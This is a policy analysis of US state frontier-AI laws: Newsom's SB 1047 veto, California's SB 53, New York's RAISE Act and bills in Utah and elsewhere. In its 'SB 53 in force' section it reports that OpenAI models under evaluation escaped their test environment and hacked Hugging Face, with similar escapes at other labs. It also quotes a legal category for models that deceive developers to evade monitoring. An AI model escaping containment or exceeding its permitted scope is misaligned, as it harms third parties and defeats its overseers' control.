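Newsom's (2024) veto message rejected two common arguments against AI regulation, that there is no problem to solve and that California has no role in regulating AI risks to national security. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and said that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe consequences. OpenAI and other opponents had asked him to leave the subject to Congress, but he sided with Wiener on that question.

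The governor's first objection was to how the bill chose which models to cover. It covered only models that were large and expensive to train, and he thought the state should consider a system's actual risks whatever its size. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. He added that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

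Supporters of the bill found this hard to believe. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that a few weeks earlier Newsom had warned about the bill's "chilling effect", chiefly on smaller companies. The bill exempted those companies, and now Newsom was criticizing the exemption. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a version that covered small models. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping it easy for start-ups to enter the market. Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto, noted that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough. The state could also have started with the largest models and extended the law later.

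Cohen's last suggestion is reasonable, though it underrates how hard it is to get a second bill past the same veto points. The complaint about false security would be stronger if the alternative had been a broader law. In September 2024 the alternative was no frontier AI law at all, and knowing this would hardly have made the public safer.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Reporters whom Mowshowitz quotes noted that a small model may help run an electrical grid or process medical records, while a large one answers customer service questions. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings.

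Whether this objection works depends on the harm. If the worry is that software will wrongly deny someone medical care, it makes sense to regulate the hospitals and insurers that use it. But SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes. Someone could get help with a weapon from an ordinary chatbot that nobody has deployed in a high-risk setting, and someone who steals a model will not follow rules about its use. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a capable general model can serve almost any purpose, and that a developer has little control over what people do with a model once they can download it. He added that the bill regulated only whether a developer could safely release a model, not the model's functions.

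Regulating uses could also burden more companies than SB 1047, which mainly put duties on the few developers that could afford to train a covered model. A business that adds an AI model to its product would have to follow rules for each purpose. One of Newsom's executive orders already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and after the veto the policy analyst Dean Ball warned that he feared similar paperwork for the wider economy.

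Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked a scientific basis. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a study of how their capabilities were developing. He mentioned forthcoming guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and risk analyses by his own agencies, and he named a group of experts to advise on new rules. The objection has some merit, because in 2024 there were no settled methods for testing whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had made much the same point about its own safety policy. But the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring tests, audits and incident reports. Mowshowitz asked why someone who wanted more evidence would reject a requirement to find out what the models could do.

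A call for more data is also an easy reason to give for a veto. Newsom called for more data when he vetoed Wiener's pharmacy bill, although the bill's sponsor said that a 2020 study had already examined the question and that the bill followed the study's recommendations.

Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024). He also called the veto a missed opportunity for California to lead, as it had on data privacy and net neutrality (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*). The advocacy group Accountable Tech told Axios that the veto was "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academia dominate, "not big tech". Google and OpenAI also welcomed the veto. Pelosi's explanation is the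 harder one to accept, because the bill's cost test would have exempted small companies that trained their own models.

### The 10^26 threshold two years later

Newsom's claim about size was partly a forecast, and later models provide some evidence for it. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year did not cross the bill's threshold. In 2024 it was natural to expect that the next generations of models would, and some probably have.

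The same day, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His example was an incident that fell outside regulation because of that threshold and involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said an advanced model had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" and named OpenAI in connection with the incident, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. The incident is better evidence for Newsom than the training figures are, because it was dangerous and didn't just involve a capable model.

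Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, used a hypothetical about Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to show how more efficient training can bring a model down to the threshold. If training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would cover it. But if methods that arrived later in 2026 made training about three times as efficient, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, right at the threshold. Any further improvement in efficiency would put such a model below it.

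Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback, can also make a model much more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. These figures do not measure compute directly, and Anthropic did not test every model in the same way. Still, they show that developers can improve a model considerably without getting better results from the first stage.

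Newsom was right that a fixed compute threshold would miss important models. He warned about smaller, specialized models, but the Claude models it missed are general-purpose systems from one of the largest developers. A lower threshold would cover many of them, and so would duties that apply to the company instead of the model. Moving to rules about high-risk uses would be a less obvious way to cover them.

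Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point". In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic has an interest in how lawmakers write these rules, but here it was arguing for wider coverage of its own models.

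A threshold of 10^25 will have the same problem if training keeps getting more efficient. Anthropic says in its proposal that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, which is closer to what Newsom asked for. But some of SB 1047's duties, such as protection against theft, applied before training began, when there was no model to test. A capability threshold therefore could not fully replace a compute threshold.

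Newsom did not mention in his message that SB 1047 had a way to deal with this. The state agency might have lowered the compute threshold in its yearly update of the definition of a covered model as training became more efficient. The bill's $100 million cost test might have been a bigger obstacle. If the agency could not change that test, as in the June version, the law would not have covered a dangerous model trained from scratch for less than $100 million, even with a lower compute threshold.

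Newsom called adaptability "critical" in his veto message, but the threshold in SB 53, which he signed a year later, is harder to change than SB 1047's would have been. Both set the threshold at 10^26. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on redefining which companies the law covers, according to a committee analysis (California State Assembly, 2025). Changing the definition would then take another bill.

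### What moved Newsom

The evidence from 2026 doesn't show why Newsom vetoed the bill. He could not have known in 2024 how much computation the Claude models of 2026 would need, and a politician's stated reason can be sound without being the real one. Mowshowitz offered three explanations: Newsom worried about the effect on innovation, the industry's lobbying worked, or he thought a veto would help him run for president. Piper was sure it was the lobbying. Neither had direct evidence of what Newsom was thinking, though large AI companies and members of Congress had pressed him for a veto.

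Ball took at least part of the veto message at face value and believed that Newsom wanted to regulate AI further. Newsom's record supports this. He signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto, and in 2025 he signed a law requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

The size threshold probably did not decide the 2024 veto, since the governor later signed SB 53, which kept it. The expert group may have changed his mind, but a simpler explanation is that he cared more about how heavy the duties were. SB 1047 would have banned unsafe releases and required outside audits, while SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks but sets no standard they have to meet.

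## What it took to get SB 53 and the RAISE Act signed

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law, and a simple bargaining model helps explain why. As an illustration, suppose AI laws run on a scale of strictness from 0, which is no law, to 10, which is the bill the legislature wants. The governor prefers a 3, and the legislature can't override a veto. Having no law is three points from the governor's preference, and so is a law at 6, so the governor will sign anything up to 6 and veto anything stricter. Legislators who know this will pass a 6, because insisting on a 10 would leave them with no law.

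The result changes if the governor can also propose the text. The governor offers a 3, and the legislators take it because they prefer a 3 to a 0. To get more, they have to convince the governor that they would refuse. If the governor believes they will turn down anything below 5, the governor will agree to a 5 rather than have no law. But refusing would hurt the legislators too, so the threat is hard to believe unless they would gain something by refusing, such as an issue to campaign on or a better chance the next year.

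The model is useful for comparing California with New York because their governors have different powers over a bill's text. Once a bill has passed, California's governor can only accept or reject it, while New York's can still ask for changes. But a real bill can't be reduced to a single number, nobody can observe a governor's preferred point, and governors also care about getting credit for a law.

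### The expert group's report

The group that Newsom asked for advice when he vetoed SB 1047 had three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the state's supreme court. It published its final report in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. Two legislative staff analyses, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), quote its main recommendations:

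- Developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them. The group pointed to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to report them voluntarily.
- Whistleblower protections could cover dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law.
- Lawmakers should concentrate on marginal risk, meaning dangers beyond those that society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.
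- No single threshold is adequate for deciding which models to cover. The state should be able to update the numbers and also to replace the measure itself.

The group also called for independent assessment of risks. Under an approach it summed up as "trust but verify," companies would design their own safety practices and others would check them.

### How SB 53 got lighter

The Senate had already passed Wiener's SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, before the final report came out, but that version did not yet contain the main duties. On July 9, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced amendments based on the group's recommendations. This was a sensible way to approach a governor who had already vetoed one bill, because Newsom had asked for the advice and would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed it.

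The July version was a good deal stricter than the law Newsom signed. On September 5, a week before the final votes, Wiener narrowed the bill. The committee's September analysis says the bill's changes since its earlier 10–0 vote there were meant to address opponents' concerns, and it lists them:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
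| Annual revenue that triggers the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changing which developers the law covers | The attorney general could do it by regulation | The Department of Technology advises, and the legislature must pass a bill |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Incidents that developers must report | Broader categories | Several categories count only if someone comes to harm |
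| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Risk assessments for models used inside the company | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |

The final version of SB 53 also exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The bill, which made California the first state with a frontier AI law, preempts city and county regulation of frontier models.

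CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation." *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Both accounts may be right, since a governor can ask for amendments that companies have lobbied for.

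The amendments did more to secure the governor's signature than to reduce the number of opponents, and they won over little of the business lobby. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. OpenAI also opposed the bill and argued for a national policy, and the Consumer Technology Association urged Newsom to veto it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Anthropic supported the bill.

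Two of the deleted provisions would have put the expert group's advice into practice. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the audits as a way to implement the group's recommendation on outside assessment. The attorney general's power to change the law's coverage would have let the state update the thresholds quickly. A state can follow the group's advice without requiring audits, and SB 53 does require large developers to explain how they use outside assessors. Still, the final law put less emphasis on verification than the experts had. Their report may well have persuaded Newsom to sign a law, but the evidence they gathered probably did not settle its terms.

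In the model's terms, the result moved toward Newsom's preferred point, even though he had no formal power to write the bill. Wiener had little reason to refuse, because another veto would almost certainly have stood and left him with nothing to show for two years of work. Wiener never tested whether Newsom would veto the July text, which was built on a report by the governor's own experts.

### What survived from SB 1047

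SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, focus on catastrophes, whistleblower protection, incident reports and plan for a public computing cluster. It turned the safety protocol into a published "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law sets no standard for how good these measures have to be.

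SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases, along with its mandatory audits, state board and identity checks on cloud customers. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but by July 2025 SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could.

SB 53 is stricter in one respect than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework, even if there is no harm or imminent threat. The final version of SB 1047 required one or the other.

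SB 53's penalties are small, however. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just meets the law's revenue test. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that took $100 million of computing power to train could have cost about $10 million. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

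Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes another late change, which limited the new protections to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects workers who report a legal violation, but the expert group had been concerned about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

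The votes on SB 53 were much like those on SB 1047. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7 on September 12, according to the Senate's floor analysis, which did not yet have the roll call. On that count, it received three fewer votes in favor than SB 1047. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), one fewer vote in favor than SB 1047 received at the same stage. Greater support in the legislature therefore can't explain why SB 53 became law, and the main difference was that the governor agreed to it.

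Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, he called the expert report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He did not repeat his complaint that SB 1047 had judged models by their size. He spent much of the letter on federal law. If Congress adopted standards at least as protective, he wrote, California should align its rules with them to spare businesses duplicate requirements. He supported a national standard only if it maintained "the high bar established by SB 53". SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives incident reports, accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule.

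### SB 53 in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated the law in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group thought OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release if it found them unclear. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said SB 53 sets a very low floor because it requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and then not violate it or lie about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law.

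Attorney General Rob Bonta said on September 30 that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Neither this nor the February statement amounts to a case under SB 53. Money may also be a constraint. When SB 53 was still a bill, the California Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not take on the work without new funding. That estimate appears to reflect an earlier version of the bill, which would have sent incident reports to the attorney general.

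The public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services has to publish yearly summaries starting in January 2027, without naming companies. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports and the Department of Technology's first advice on whom the law should cover are due the same month. Wiener said early in 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

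The most serious test came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI then disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, but none of this triggered SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

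The state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" makes this easy to understand. It has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
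2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

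A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone fits none of the first three categories. It could fit the fourth only if it had deceived its developer and made a catastrophe more likely. Some categories in the earlier version of SB 53 did not require actual harm, so the amendments may have opened the gap that the July incident exposed, though this depends on how the earlier text would have applied.

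Wiener argued afterwards that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. But SB 1047 would have applied to OpenAI only if its models had exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI's definition closely matches the Hugging Face hack, so the change would address similar incidents but do little about other kinds of danger.

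### New York's chapter amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. Its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, had already given up the outside audits and whistleblower protection in their original proposal. Bores said that state labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

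The bill still banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule that California had abandoned. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have to publish a redacted safety protocol and report incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The Senate vote on June 12 was nearly unanimous, Andrews reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

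Governor Kathy Hochul used almost all of the time she had to act on the RAISE Act. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, explains that a New York governor can wait before requesting a bill, and then has ten days to act on it during the session or 30 days outside it. If Hochul had done nothing by the end of the year, the bill would have died by pocket veto. In California, a bill normally becomes law if the governor doesn't act. Because New York's rule favors the status quo, the sponsors came under more pressure as December went on.

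A New York governor who likes part of a bill can also ask for chapter amendments. The procedure has four steps:

1. The governor agrees on changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders.
2. The governor signs the original bill, which becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.
3. The leaders introduce a second bill containing the changes, usually when the legislature returns in January.
4. Both houses pass the second bill, and the governor signs it.

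The changes can range from corrected wording to a complete rewrite. This gives the governor the proposal power described in the model, after the legislature has finished voting on the first bill. It also lets the governor avoid publicly vetoing a popular bill.

The governor signs the bill before the legislature passes the amendments it promised. If the legislature broke that promise, the original bill would stay in force. But legislators have a good reason to keep their word, since next year's bills will need the governor's signature too. The procedure is also routine. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026), the official transcript for January 28, records senators passing the RAISE amendments in the same sitting as at least nine other bills tied to laws from 2025. Most of them took less than a minute to read and vote on.

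### The deal of December 19

Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. She treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors thought it weakened their bill too much to accept, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState reported that she had threatened to veto the bill unless she got the California text. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

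Technology lobbyists had pressed for the same outcome, arguing that uniform state laws would give companies certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. The argument has some force, since different definitions and deadlines in two states would make compliance harder without necessarily making anyone safer. But the common standard didn't have to be the weaker one, because a company could also have followed New York's stricter rules in both states.

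The sponsors held out and got some of their bill back. The final agreement requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having enough information to reasonably believe it did, while SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they "handle" catastrophic risks, where SB 53 asks how they "approach" them. These two small edits could give the attorney general a better argument against a company that publishes only vague promises.

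A more important gain was a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will be funded by fees from large developers and can write rules to implement the law. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. No California agency has comparable power over developers.

The sponsors gave up the ban on unsafe release, most of the penalties, and coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. They also gave up the original coverage test, which applied to models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. Most duties now apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. City & State noted that this could leave out start-ups with billions in investment but few sales, and Chinese companies with lower revenue. MultiState thought the old and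 new tests would both cover the most advanced developers.

California had already enacted SB 53, which may partly explain why Bores and Gounardes could refuse Hochul's first offer when Wiener had accepted so much. SB 53 was due to take effect in January and would cover the same large companies, so New Yorkers would get much of the benefit even if Hochul vetoed the RAISE Act. A copy of SB 53 would therefore have added little, and the sponsors risked little by rejecting it. Bores was also running for Congress and could have campaigned on a veto. He was already a target of Leading the Future, a campaign group that had attacked the RAISE Act.

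By the same reasoning, Hochul had less to lose from a veto, so the simple model predicts that she wouldn't accept anything stricter than SB 53. She accepted stricter terms, probably because she wanted to be seen signing an AI safety law. President Trump had issued his executive order against state AI laws a week earlier, and Hochul presented the RAISE Act as a response to federal inaction. This is a guess, but it fits her public statements better than the idea that she cared only about how strict the text was.

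### The law of March 2026

The legislature carried out its part of the deal by passing S. 8828, the second bill. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on January 28, 2026. Senator Walczyk cast the only no vote, and did the same on at least five other bills that day. The Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of the year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

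The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals and replaces the entire article that the RAISE Act had added to state law, and delays the start to January 1, 2027. The original act was to take effect 90 days after it became law, which would have been March 19, counting from December 19. The stricter text therefore appears to have been in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement. The episode shows how much a governor relies on the legislature's good faith in this procedure.

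Under the new text, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The office can't refuse a company because its model is dangerous, even though the requirement resembles a license to operate.

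The New York office must also agree to the schedule if a developer wants to report on the risks of its internal models less often than every three months. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule itself. Starting in 2028, the New York office will publish an annual report and can recommend changes to the law.

### Four versions compared

The SB 1047 column describes the text Newsom vetoed. The first RAISE column describes the bill as the legislature passed it in June 2025, and the second describes the law as amended in March 2026.

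| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and some models built on them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and some distilled models | Same as SB 53 |
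| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on critical safety risks | No | No |
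| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Existing state agency and a new board; attorney general enforces | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces |

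SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count as restraint, and both became law only after being weakened. The pattern is clearest for bans on unsafe release. Legislators in both states passed one, but each governor either vetoed the bill that contained it or insisted on a law without it.

### A floor or a ceiling

Bores said the New York deal proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed it was. He and Gounardes said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that their law set a new floor, and they listed the ways it went beyond California's. Andrews reported that Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the two laws "the starting point, not the finish line".

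*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) also treats SB 53 as a first step and credits it with inspiring laws in New York and Illinois. It argues that the law will produce evidence for later policies if California makes good choices about matters such as how detailed the frameworks should be and which incidents to look at first. The coauthors include Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, so they have reason to hope the approach succeeds. They still conclude that the state needs better ways to assess models and more information on serious incidents.

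Critics can point to how Hochul used SB 53. The RAISE Act had passed both houses with a release ban and fines of up to $30 million. After California enacted SB 53, a weaker law, Hochul made its text her opening offer. She described the result as "a unified benchmark" for the two states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* noted that the closer match could make compliance easier for large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed having similar laws in two large states. If every later state starts from the same text, the additional laws may place few new limits on developers.

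The New York deal supports the critics on the most important point, which is what a developer may release. New York went beyond SB 53 on deadlines, oversight and repeat fines, but SB 53 worked as a ceiling on release rules. SB 53 did not necessarily cause New York to drop its release ban, because Hochul might have rejected the ban anyway. Without a California law to copy, she might also have vetoed the whole bill, especially with the federal government threatening states that regulated AI.

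The limits on what a governor will sign can also change with the governor. Wiener predicted that mandatory audits could return under California's next one. New York's new law copies California's four categories of critical safety incidents, so an incident like the Hugging Face hack could again fall outside the reporting duty. But New York may not need another bill to require more reporting, because the office in the Department of Financial Services can consider additional requirements by regulation. In California, a broader duty to report would have to pass both houses and get the governor's signature.

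## Frontier AI bills in other states in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law. The law required outside audits, which California and New York had dropped from their bills. Utah's legislature, controlled by the president's party, never held a floor vote on a lighter bill. Governors limited how far the laws went in California and New York, but legislative leaders mattered more in these other states, mostly because they could decline to call a vote.

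### How many bills became law

States pass only a small share of the AI bills they introduce. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills introduced and 144 enacted in 2025, compared with 634 introduced and 99 enacted in 2024. The share that became law fell from about 16 percent to about 12 percent.

Those totals cover AI bills of every kind. Only two of the 2025 laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, put a full set of safety duties on frontier developers. The IAPP found that at least a dozen states were considering frontier model bills in their 2026 sessions. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by July 1. None was a full frontier law, though the Illinois bill was about to be signed. Connecticut had enacted one piece of the California and New York model, whistleblower protection for employees of frontier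 developers, but not the risk assessments or incident reports.

Federal pressure may have discouraged some states. Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, found that 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July 1, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. But states under full Republican control (61 percent) were nearly as likely to have done so as states under full Democratic control (69 percent). Many of the new laws dealt with child safety or data centers, areas that Trump's December 2025 order had said the federal government should leave to the states.

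The main bills outside California and New York ended up as follows:

| Bill | Type | Furthest stage | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah HB 286 | Restraint | House floor | House leaders set it aside, and it died without a final vote |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Restraint | Passed the Senate | The House speaker refused to bring it up in March 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Restraint | In the legislature | Not close to final approval in June 2026 |
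| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Restraint | In the legislature | Still at an early stage in June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Restraint | Signed | Law since July 6, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Deregulation | Senate committee | Missed the committee deadline in May 2026 |

### How Utah's bill died

Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House who used to manage sales teams at Google and Workday, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The version the committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), was close to SB 53. It used the same compute and revenue thresholds and would have required developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It did not ban unsafe releases or require audits.

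The bill went further than California's law in a few places. A large developer would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. Whistleblower protection would have extended beyond safety staff. A developer would have had to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, and a loss of control if it showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. That wording might have covered an incident like the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 did not cover.

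News reports disagree about the order of events, and the order matters for judging what the White House did. The dates come from PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill tracker's record, except where another source is named:

- January 27: A House committee approves the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).
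- Early February: White House officials begin urging Fiefia to drop the bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on February 15, reported several such conversations over the previous two weeks.
- February 5: The House circles the bill, which means setting it aside on the floor calendar. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, made the motion.
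- February 12: The White House sends a memo against the bill to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate.
- March 3: The House returns the bill to its Rules Committee.
- March 6: The House strikes the bill's enacting clause, the formula that would make it law, and files it away.

The memo came a week after the House first set the bill aside, so it can't have caused that decision, although Utah Public Radio reported the events in the reverse order. The earlier phone calls could have caused it, but nobody has shown that they did. The memo probably mattered more for what followed, because a bill that has been set aside, or "circled", can come back to the floor and this one never did. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had created "enough confusion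 and conflicting opinions to doom it".

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without giving a legal argument. A source told Axios that the White House had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that an official had said there was nothing Fiefia could do to make him happy. Wiener could get Newsom to sign SB 53 by weakening it, but Fiefia had no similar option because the White House apparently preferred no law to any version of his.

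The president has no vote in the Utah legislature, so the White House needed someone in Utah to act on its objection. House Speaker Mike Schultz, also a Republican, told reporters that he understood the objection. In *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, Cabrera (2026) quotes his concern about states "telling the federal government" what to do on national security. This describes the bill poorly, because the bill put duties on companies, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let developers redact their plans to protect national security. Cabrera also reports that Republican leaders worried more broadly that rules on how companies develop AI would drive those companies abroad. Fiefia answered that he was only asking companies to explain how they would keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents.

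Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon such bills. A group of parents whose children had died after online harms asked Utah's leaders to advance the bill, which they called "the bare minimum", but the House did not call a vote.

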